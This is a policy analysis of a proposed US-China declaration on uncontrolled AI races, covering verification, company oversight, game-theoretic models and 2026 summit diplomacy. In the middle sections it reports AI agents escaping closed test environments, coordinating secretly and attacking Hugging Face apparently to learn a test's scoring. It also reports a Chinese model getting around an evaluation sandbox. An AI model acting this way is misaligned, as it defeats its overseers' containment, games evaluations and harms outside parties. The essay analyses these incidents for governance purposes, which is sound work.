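Beijing prefers to separate "genuine security threats" from technological competition, which seems sensible, but the examples officials give don't fit the distinction the declaration needs. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Both are worried about the other country's AI when it works as intended. The agenda Bessent previewed in August, on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, was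 also about who controls the models.

The two governments could agree on a list of genuine threats (cyberattacks, weapons, terrorism) without agreeing on anything about AI that acts outside human control. An earlier paper, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and corporate documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy, and good agreement on transparency and reliability. Negotiators who wanted a quick success could therefore define control as reliability, but the resulting declaration would only be about well-made software.

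### The companies that build the systems

The illustrative text does not mention private companies, which build nearly all the systems that the declaration would be about. Its phrase "neither side" naturally means the two governments. International law generally does not hold a state responsible for what a private company does unless the state directed it. If an American laboratory lost control of a model it was building for its own reasons, the US government could argue that it had sought no advantage and so had not breached clause 3.

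Clause 3 also fails to cover competition within each country. It refers to advantage "over the other", meaning the other country, but the Center for American Progress points out that there are two races. American laboratories also compete fiercely with one another, as do Chinese ones. A company that rushed out a dangerous model to beat a domestic rival would not breach clause 3.

A better version would say that neither side will seek such an advantage "or allow companies under its jurisdiction to do so". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which both countries belong, is a precedent. It makes states responsible for private activities in space and requires them to authorise and continuously supervise those activities. Similar wording for AI would oblige each government to know what its laboratories were doing, so neither would benefit from not knowing.

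The Chinese government already has many of the tools. Sheehan describes mandatory registration and testing for models, combined with technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together. In May 2026 three agencies issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

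These powers have limits. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in the DigiChina forum that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish. But some failures happen before release, when such rules don't yet apply. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were internal. Regulators also have many models to oversee, since China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to The Korea Times.

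Washington has fewer formal controls on AI than Beijing, but it has used them. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, nominally voluntary system that works like licensing for frontier models. The administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI from January 2028. A declaration would not add to these powers, because a political commitment between presidents does not become domestic law. Trump could not use clause 3 to order a laboratory to stop training a model. He would need a statute or an existing power such as export control.

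Each government would also want proof that the other was restraining its own companies. The China Central Television post that asked for the distinction about genuine threats also demanded that the United States first show that its rules work on American firms. It called on Washington to investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish the rules for identifying dangerous models and submit the firms to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress considers this mostly done already. That assessment is generous, because the federal rules are secret and the Illinois audits have not begun.

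China's own method would be equally hard to check from abroad. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

The companies will decide anything the governments leave out. They choose when to run a new model internally, how much testing is enough, how fast to proceed and whether to report a near miss. They might not draw the lesson the governments intend. The Korea Times reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up to reach the level at which they can "also feel the risks". He acknowledged the need for balance, but clause 1 would not prevent developers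 from speeding up.

### What would make a breach recognisable?

On 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" because super intelligence, his term for AI in general, "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which reported the remarks, notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Neither country can breach a promise that has no announced terms. Three additions would change this, and none requires foreign inspectors.

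The declaration would commit both governments to **a definition**, which should begin with an observable event, such as a model leaving a closed test and acting on outside systems without authorisation. Chinese officials already talk this way. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the internet regulator called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments, evade safety limits and attack real outside systems, according to Outlook India. That fairly describes what OpenAI's models did. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did part of this when it got around the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Such a definition would miss a well-behaved system that nobody could stop, but it would let the governments count incidents.

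Each government would name a contact office, and the other would promise to report such events to it within a fixed time, say three days. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism of this kind in September 2026. By mid-November it was not yet working, and communication still depended largely on senior officials contacting each other directly, according to VOA. With an office and a deadline in place, failing to report an incident would itself be a breach, which the other government could see as soon as a victim went public.

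The declaration would commit the two governments to **a date** for talks. Without a deadline, a government can postpone talks indefinitely without refusing them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a September promise to meet by November. That promise commits the two sides to little, but from 1 December any reporter could ask whether they had kept it.

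Even with all three additions, much would stay hidden. If a company lost control of a model inside its own buildings and no outsider was harmed, other governments would learn of it only from the company, a leak or their spies. Outsiders would also see more of China's systems than of America's, because Chinese developers often publish their models' parameters, which anyone can download and test, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. Nor would the additions expose a government that knowingly used an uncontrolled system in secret, which is what clause 3 is meant to prevent.

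Each addition gives somebody a reason not to sign. A definition based on events would put American companies at fault for what happened in July 2026 and expose Moonshot to the same charge. A reporting deadline would require each side to tell its rival about its own weaknesses, possibly before fixing them. American officials might fear giving Beijing a say over American companies, and Chinese officials might suspect the definition would expand to cover their most successful exports. The 1985 superiority clause was acceptable partly because it did not define its terms. Sheehan, who favours engagement, thinks mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible at present.

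The objection is strong against the definition but much weaker against the channel and the deadline. The governments have already discussed a channel and announced a deadline for talks, so a declaration that included both would commit them to little that is new, although the delay in setting up the channel shows that even this is not guaranteed. The presidents could sign a declaration that includes a contact point and a date, and leave the definition to the first round of talks. But clauses 2 and 3 would remain almost impossible to enforce until those talks succeeded, and either government could prevent agreement by continuing to dispute what control means.

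## Is an AI race unwinnable in the way nuclear war is?

An AI race is only partly like nuclear war in this respect. A nuclear war between large nuclear powers is unwinnable because the side that attacks will suffer retaliation, whereas an AI race is unwinnable only if whoever finishes first fails to control what they have built, and nobody knows how likely that is. Since the two governments have no agreed test of control, a declaration could for now work only through their beliefs about AI and about each other.

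### Fighting a war and competing in arms

The 1985 sentence ruled out fighting a nuclear war but not competing in nuclear arms. Washington and Moscow have spent trillions of dollars on that competition, according to *The Path to AI Arms Control*. A government that believes nobody can win a nuclear war may still want more weapons, or better-hidden ones, to make sure it can retaliate.

Building and using are harder to separate for AI than for nuclear weapons. A state can build a warhead and leave it in a silo for forty years, but a superintelligence that nobody can control might start doing harm as soon as its makers run it, whatever they meant to use it for. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash as writing that, in the view of people who fear losing control, making such a system and "firing"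 it "are the same action".

Ash concludes that nuclear restraint is no precedent for AI. A nuclear power can refrain from attacking and keep its missiles in case the other side attacks, but a government that chose not to build superintelligence would have nothing to respond with if its rival built it in secret and managed to control it.

The post draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same observation. Each country is tempted to build nuclear weapons whatever the other does, but not to use them as long as the other can retaliate. If running a superintelligence is like firing a nuclear weapon, then deciding to race is like deciding to fire, and a statement about fighting a nuclear war is the right model for one about an AI race.

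This reply works best for the final step, when a developer decides whether to run a system that might escape control. It works less well for the earlier years, when companies build systems they can control and earn money from. Nobody can say in advance which system will be the dangerous one. For those years, the 1985 clause on military superiority is the closer model.

### What people had seen

By 1985 everyone knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city, because the United States had destroyed two. Governments could also estimate the results of a war. *The Path to AI Arms Control* cites a 1962 American intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

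Sullivan argues that nuclear weapons were more predictable than AI. A warhead might be somewhat bigger or a missile somewhat faster, he writes, "but you basically knew what you were dealing with". Views on AI range from a "normal" technology that will take decades to spread to an explosion of superintelligence within a few years.

Saying that an AI race cannot be won requires a much larger inference than Reagan and Gorbachev made about nuclear war. A defender of the comparison can reply that nobody had seen a war between two nuclear powers either, but Reagan and Gorbachev could infer its outcome from two bombings, many tests and extensive calculations. Predicting the outcome of an AI race means reasoning from today's AI to a superintelligence that nobody has built.

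Some experts doubt that the question is well posed. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They point out that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a good reason not to ignore the danger, but it doesn't help estimate how large the danger is.

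The LessWrong post draws a closer parallel with the Manhattan Project, when some scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. They calculated before the first test that the probability was small. AI developers have no established theory that would let them calculate whether a future system will obey them.

The best new evidence for the no-winner claim comes from the incidents of 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite three reports on them, by OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group METR, which tests AI systems. In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed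 the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

A leading developer's instructions and its closed test environment both failed in the same incident, and the developer learned what had happened only after the victim did. A government can no longer safely assume that whoever builds an AI system also controls it, even if the system is well short of superintelligence.

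But OpenAI later contained the agents, which seem to have been trying to earn a score rather than gain lasting power. One attack is also too little evidence to tell how often better safeguards would fail, or whether systems get harder to control as they become more capable. Hiroshima showed what a weapon does when it works as intended, whereas the attack on Hugging Face showed what software can do when safeguards fail, and developers can improve safeguards. The attack should raise anyone's estimate of the risk, but it does not establish whether the race can be won.

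### Retaliation and failure

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit the threat of nuclear retaliation, or a "second strike", with keeping the Cold War peace. An attacker would lose its cities even if it made no mistakes and all its missiles worked perfectly, because enough of the other side's weapons would survive.

The winner of an AI race faces no automatic punishment like nuclear retaliation, and would be harmed only if its own system failed. Better safety research could therefore make the race winnable, whereas no amount of care by an attacker would have made nuclear war winnable while the defender could still strike back. So the claim that nobody can win an AI race might stop being true, unlike the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won.

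Defenders of the comparison can point to sabotage as another possible form of retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI. *Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes their idea as a "deterrence regime" modelled on mutual assured destruction. If the threat worked, nobody could win the race, for much the same reason that nobody could have won a nuclear war in 1985.

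Rendall and colleagues are unsure that the threat of sabotage would work. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Even then, the threat of sabotage would make the race unwinnable whether or not anyone could control the resulting AI, so it supports a different claim from the one in the proposed declaration.

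Nuclear weapons also affect how much a controlled superintelligence would be worth. Some analysts fear that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon, in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, the country that came second would keep its deterrent. It might be poorer and weaker, but its rival could not simply dictate to it, so both winning and losing would matter less than supporters of a race suppose.

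AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect. A state can usually avoid nuclear retaliation by not launching a first strike, but declining to build superintelligence gives it no protection if its rival builds one and loses control.

### Three games

Simple games help show when restraint makes sense. In each, two sides choose whether to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are illustrative, and higher ones are better.

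| One side's payoff | Game A: nobody controls the result | Game B: racing alone is worse than mutual restraint | Game C: racing alone is better than mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other holds back | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| When holding back pays | It is never worse | When the other is at least 50 per cent likely to hold back | Never |

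**Game A** assumes the no-winner claim is literally true. Any race ends in ruin, so a side that races gets 0 whatever the other side does. A side that holds back gets 4 if the other side also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, so a side can gain only by holding back.

A reader of the LessWrong post suggested a game of this kind and called it "Doomsday". The author replied that, in his model, the game arises only if the winner is certain to lose control. He added that it would apply more widely if the losing side's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

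Game theorists call **Game B** a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for rabbits, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half.

If a country is 40 per cent confident that the other will hold back, racing is slightly better, with an expected payoff of 1.8 against 1.6. At 60 per cent, holding back is slightly better, with 2.4 against 2.2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on how much the two countries trust each other.

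**Game C** is a prisoner's dilemma. Holding back is still worth 4*p*, but racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

Games B and C differ only in the payoff from racing alone, which is 3 in one and 5 in the other. The LessWrong post models this payoff using *q*, the chance of losing control of the AI. If winning with a controlled AI is worth *W*, losing control is worth −*D*, and mutual restraint is worth 0, then racing alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. When *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

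The changeover comes at a 10 per cent risk of ruin if ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 per cent if ruin is only as bad as winning is good. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. A commenter objected that a leader who hoped to escape ageing and death through superintelligence might value winning extremely highly, which would raise the risk at which the changeover comes.

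Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result with a different model. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and both suffer a shared cost if either accelerates. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A careful country facing an accelerating rival gets there first with probability *x*, so accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds the shared cost, and a coordination game like Game B if the gain is smaller.

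If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, for example, the gain is 1.6. Both countries would then keep accelerating if the shared cost were 1, but mutual caution would be stable if it were 2.

In other models too, a large enough danger makes cooperation possible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* calls the race a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

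A president cannot use any of these models to determine which game he is in, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The two governments might also disagree about which game they are in, and a government that thinks it is in Game C will race even if its rival thinks they are in Game A.

### What words can do in each game

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it, isn't bound by it, and nobody can check it. A declaration without enforcement comes close to being cheap talk, though a president who broke one would suffer some embarrassment. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, propose two tests of whether a listener should believe a promise. A promise is "self-signaling" if only a speaker who intends to keep it would want it to be believed. It is "self-committing" if being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it.

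In Game A, statements can help by showing what each side believes. A side that understands the game needs no promise from its rival, since restraint is never worse than racing. The danger is that one side wrongly thinks it could control the result. A government with good reason to think the result could not be controlled would want to tell its rival, because the rival's mistake would ruin both of them.

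Farrell and Rabin illustrate when such a message is credible with a worker who tells an employer how able she is. The employer can believe her if she would be happy only in a job that suits her ability, because she then has no reason to lie. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able.

A government that secretly expected to control superintelligence would gain from persuading its rival that nobody could. A suspicious rival might therefore doubt a bare statement that nobody can win. Test results and incident reports would be more persuasive because the rival could examine them.

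Vagueness might also help. Farrell and Rabin describe a speaker with a mild incentive to exaggerate. The listener cannot trust an exact figure, because the speaker would inflate it a little. But if the speaker can send only rough messages, such as "low" and "high", the smallest possible exaggeration may be too big to be tempting. Similarly, two governments could believe each other when they call a risk serious, even if neither would believe the other's percentage.

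In Game B, a declaration can help by raising trust. If it moved each side from 40 to 60 per cent confidence in the other's restraint, both would switch from racing to holding back. The promise is also self-committing, because a side that expects its rival to believe it and hold back does better by holding back too, getting 4 instead of 3. A joint text has an advantage over separate statements because, as Farrell and Rabin note, matching announcements reinforce each other, while conflicting ones cancel out. But misplaced trust leaves a side worse off, since it gets 0 instead of 1 if it holds back while its rival races.

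Talking does not help in Game C. Each side wants the other to hold back, whether or not it plans to do the same, and a side whose promise is believed gets 5 by breaking it and 4 by keeping it. Farrell and Rabin answer "Clearly not" to the question of whether two players can talk their way out of a prisoner's dilemma.

In experiments with moderate stakes, people often cooperate even when they could gain by cheating, as if they disliked cheating someone who was cooperating. But it would be rash to expect the same of governments that think their survival is at stake.

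Enforcement could keep both countries cautious in Game C, because a penalty for racing changes the payoffs. Repeated play could do the same, since a country that cheats in one round can expect its rival to retaliate in the next. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the game ends once AGI arrives. They find that the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both countries careful if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if, until it does, both do better by being cautious than by rushing. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, which is when both countries would need it most.

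### A promise from a side that means to race

Even in Game B, there is a serious objection to relying on promises. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that in a stag hunt, a player who plans to hunt rabbits still gains if the other player hunts the stag. In Game B, a side that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival races, so it would promise restraint as readily as an honest side. If honest and dishonest governments would both sign the declaration, neither government should become more confident of the other's restraint because the other signed.

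Farrell and Rabin accept that the promise is not self-signaling, but they still "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring the hunters together. Their version of the hunt is harder than Game B. A hunter gets 9 for a shared stag, 8 for hunting rabbits while the other hunts the stag, and 7 if both hunt rabbits, so each needs to be 87.5 per cent sure that the other will hunt the stag before doing the same.

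Farrell and Rabin compare the problem to two companies that would both profit from producing less. Each would want the other to cut output even if it didn't plan to cut its own, so by Aumann's reasoning their talk should be harmless. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from discussing prices, and they note that experiments generally support the suspicion that such talk is not harmless.

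There is another reason to think they are right about Game B. A rational side would plan to race only because it expected its rival to race. If it then thought its rival believed its promise not to race, it would expect the rival to hold back, and would do better by holding back too. So planning to deceive makes sense only for a side that cannot or will not change its mind.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's conjecture in the laboratory. Messages worked well when the sender spoke before choosing what to do, but had little effect when the receiver knew that the sender had already chosen.

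A declaration's promise of restraint would therefore be more believable before a government had committed itself to a crash programme than afterwards. It would be less believable from a president who could not stop his country's companies, because those companies might already have made their choices. The laboratory evidence comes from people playing for small sums, so it gives only a rough idea of how rival governments would treat each other's promises.

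### Racing when catastrophe is likely

One bleak argument against a declaration is that even a very high risk would not stop the race. *The Nuclear Fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute in January 2026, makes a version of this argument. It notes that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but the winner of an AI race would gain sole supremacy while sharing the risk of extinction with everyone else. Washington and Beijing could both know the technology was unsafe and still race, because each would see certain defeat and the loss of its sovereignty as worse. The article calls this situation the "suicide region".

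Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out the same idea mathematically. Suppose a system is worth *V* to the country that deploys it first, costs *I* to build and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss of *D*. In the simplest case, where the loser gets no share of the prize, the two expected payoffs are:

- **Leader:** π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
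- **Follower:** −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. The country prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. But leading has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. When *V* is between those two values, the country deploys even though it expects a net loss.

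If the building cost is 1, the chance of safety is even and a catastrophe means a loss of 10, a country would deploy for any prize above 2, although the gamble breaks even only at 12. If the loss were 100, the break-even prize would rise to 102, but the country would still deploy for any prize above 2. In Tan's model, a greater danger therefore does not slow the race and only widens the range of prizes for which racing is rational for each country but irrational for the world.

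Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which the side that waits survives. The expected catastrophe counts against attacking but not against waiting, so it does not cancel out, and the prize needed to justify an attack rises with the damage. With the same numbers, the prize would have to be 12, and then 102 when the damage is greater.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the rival will deploy. The follower faces a possible catastrophe because the other country deploys, but if both waited, there would be no catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while in his model the rival is already accelerating. Game B leads to the same recommendation for a side that is certain its rival will race. Tan's result therefore shows that a declaration would have to come before each side became certain the other would race, not that it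 would be useless.

The Lowy Institute's version also depends on defeat being terrible. Tan's equations do not require this, since a follower whose rival succeeds gets nothing. The LessWrong post notes that making defeat worse never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the trust that restraint requires. In the post's model, suppose winning is worth 1, ruin is worth −9, the chance of losing control is 20 per cent and each racer is equally likely to finish first. If defeat is worth −1, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If defeat is as bad as ruin, that threshold rises to 80 per cent.

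Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power matter because a government that expects to keep its nuclear deterrent even if it loses the race can take a greater risk in trusting its rival to hold back.

Tan also doubts that smaller disasters would slow anyone down, because the prize for winning would remain. Abraham and colleagues allow that minor accidents could cause a public backlash, stall development and so reduce the advantage of hurrying. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after the 2026 incidents, which partly fits Abraham and colleagues' view, but they then largely resumed, which fits Tan's.

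A declaration could even give both presidents a reason to hurry, if it made them more afraid of losing control but left each convinced that the other's laboratories were more careless. Tan considers a country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Its incentive to deploy first rises by *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If it gives itself a 60 per cent chance of a safe system and its rival 40 per cent, and *D* is 10, the incentive rises by 2. That is more than the whole building cost in the earlier example, so the country would deploy first even if there were no prize for doing so.

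The Lowy Institute concludes that stopping the race requires changing the incentives and that "we cannot rely on trust". Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize with the loser. As the loser's guaranteed share approaches half, finishing first matters less, so the prize needed to trigger a rush grows without limit. The two presidents could promise such sharing in a declaration, but the winner would have to keep the promise only after winning, and if victory brought the dominance that Tan assumes, the loser could not enforce it.

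## Do the American and Chinese governments accept the premise?

Neither government has publicly accepted the claim that nobody can win an uncontrolled AI race. Xi has repeatedly called for humans to keep control of AI, but a country can want that and still try to build the most advanced systems first. Trump moved towards joint safety measures in late 2026 while insisting that the race has a winner. The two presidents met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen that year but issued no joint text on AI, so the record consists of separate government accounts and remarks by officials.

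### Beijing, May 2026

Neither government mentioned AI in its main account of Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang answered seven questions, on subjects from Taiwan to student exchanges, without mentioning AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published two days later, covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI.

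The agreement on AI became public through officials' remarks, first from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). He was answering a question at a daily briefing and gave no date or agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

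In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society traces part of the momentum for the dialogue to China's reaction to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. Chinese officials at first suspected American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyber tools and keep them from China while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed.

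That worry gives Beijing an incentive to agree on rules about misuse and on ways to communicate in a crisis. But it also gives Beijing a reason to catch up, because the fear is of AI that works well for its American owners. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, writes in the same forum that Mythos sharpened concern in both capitals about loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological risks. If he is right, Beijing fears both losing control of AI and falling behind the United States.

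In May, Wang said that China and the United States both "lose from confrontation" and that competition should not become "a zero-sum game". This resembles the no-winner claim, but he was describing the whole relationship, and his argument would hold even if every AI system stayed fully under its makers' control.

### Washington, September 2026

The September summit produced the year's firmest results, because both governments published them. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI a few days earlier, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as candid and constructive, which are standard terms for talks that have not settled much. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi appealed for human control of AI at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs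 on the technology.

Two days later, in separate but nearly matching statements, the governments announced the AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to CBS News, the Chinese statement was one page long and gave little detail. It also included an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents.

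Trump indicated the same day that he thought he had conceded little, telling reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes." He claimed that the US led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and said he was not looking to open up American technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

That position rules out pacing but not an incident channel, since a government can report that a model has escaped without handing it over. Exchanging safety research is only partly compatible with it, because methods for testing a model can reveal what the model can do.

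On 10 November, Bessent described a somewhat more ambitious dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This is close to an American endorsement of human control over AI in general, but the Treasury secretary made it in prepared remarks, and the presidents had not put it in a text. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

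### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly before they and Putin issued their declaration on nuclear war. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when the article appeared.

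In Xinhua's wording, carried by Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". By calling for coordination against these risks, he came fairly close to saying that the danger is shared. But "safety risks" is a broad term in Chinese policy and can include the content a chatbot produces.

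The understanding that humans must be involved in military AI decisions has a weaker basis. It rests on Bessent's CNBC interview of 20 November, in which he also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In Xinhua's wording, Xi called for human control in general, without mentioning armies.

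There are still decent reasons to believe Bessent. Beijing confirmed his account of the May agreement within days, so he has been right before about what Xi accepted. In Lima, China had also accepted human control of nuclear launch decisions, and it later extended the principle to all relevant weapons systems in its own policy. The agreement he described would be a modest step beyond that. The doubt is mostly about what it covers. Udinmwen points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

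Both armed forces have reasons to interpret the understanding loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He fears that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. In the United States, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), a reporter for The Epoch Times.

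Congress could legislate to give the American side of the understanding a firmer basis. Frudd notes that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither bill has passed.

Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi at his news conference on 20 November. He had gone a little further in a Fox News interview after the summit, saying, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes." He ruled out any regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

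This was a real change of tone from September, when Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails, arguing that they might cause the United States to lose its lead. KJZZ links the change to domestic problems, including a series of technology outages that led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters in the November midterm elections had also opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. Trump may have been responding to the incidents themselves or to the politics around them. In either case, he had not said what the guardrails would contain, so the change is hard to measure.

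The two governments had promised a further AI exchange in November. No separate session that month is publicly known, but they may count the leaders' talks in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said in advance would move the dialogue forward. The presidents are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where their attention will be divided between AI, tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

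### A race that America must win

The Trump administration had committed itself to racing well before these meetings. Its national AI strategy of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, described a contest for global dominance. Trump still described AI as a race in 2026, at the news conference where he announced joint guardrails. He said that the United States was first in AI, China second and nobody else close, and added, "But whoever wins SI wins."

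The quotation comes from The Epoch Times, a newspaper very hostile to the Chinese government. It is credible because it nearly repeats Trump's remark of 13 September, with "SI" in place of "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so he may have meant leadership in chips, chatbots and factory software rather than victory in a race to build something smarter than people. If so, he has not considered the claim that nobody can win an uncontrolled race. Either way, he has not exempted uncontrolled systems from his rule, as supporters of that claim would want.

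Trump also rejects international rules. According to VOA, he has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said "we have to be careful". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

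A short declaration by two presidents would not be global regulation, and Trump could present it as a deal between the only two countries that matter. His objection to rules is therefore less of an obstacle than his belief about what the winner of the AI race would gain.

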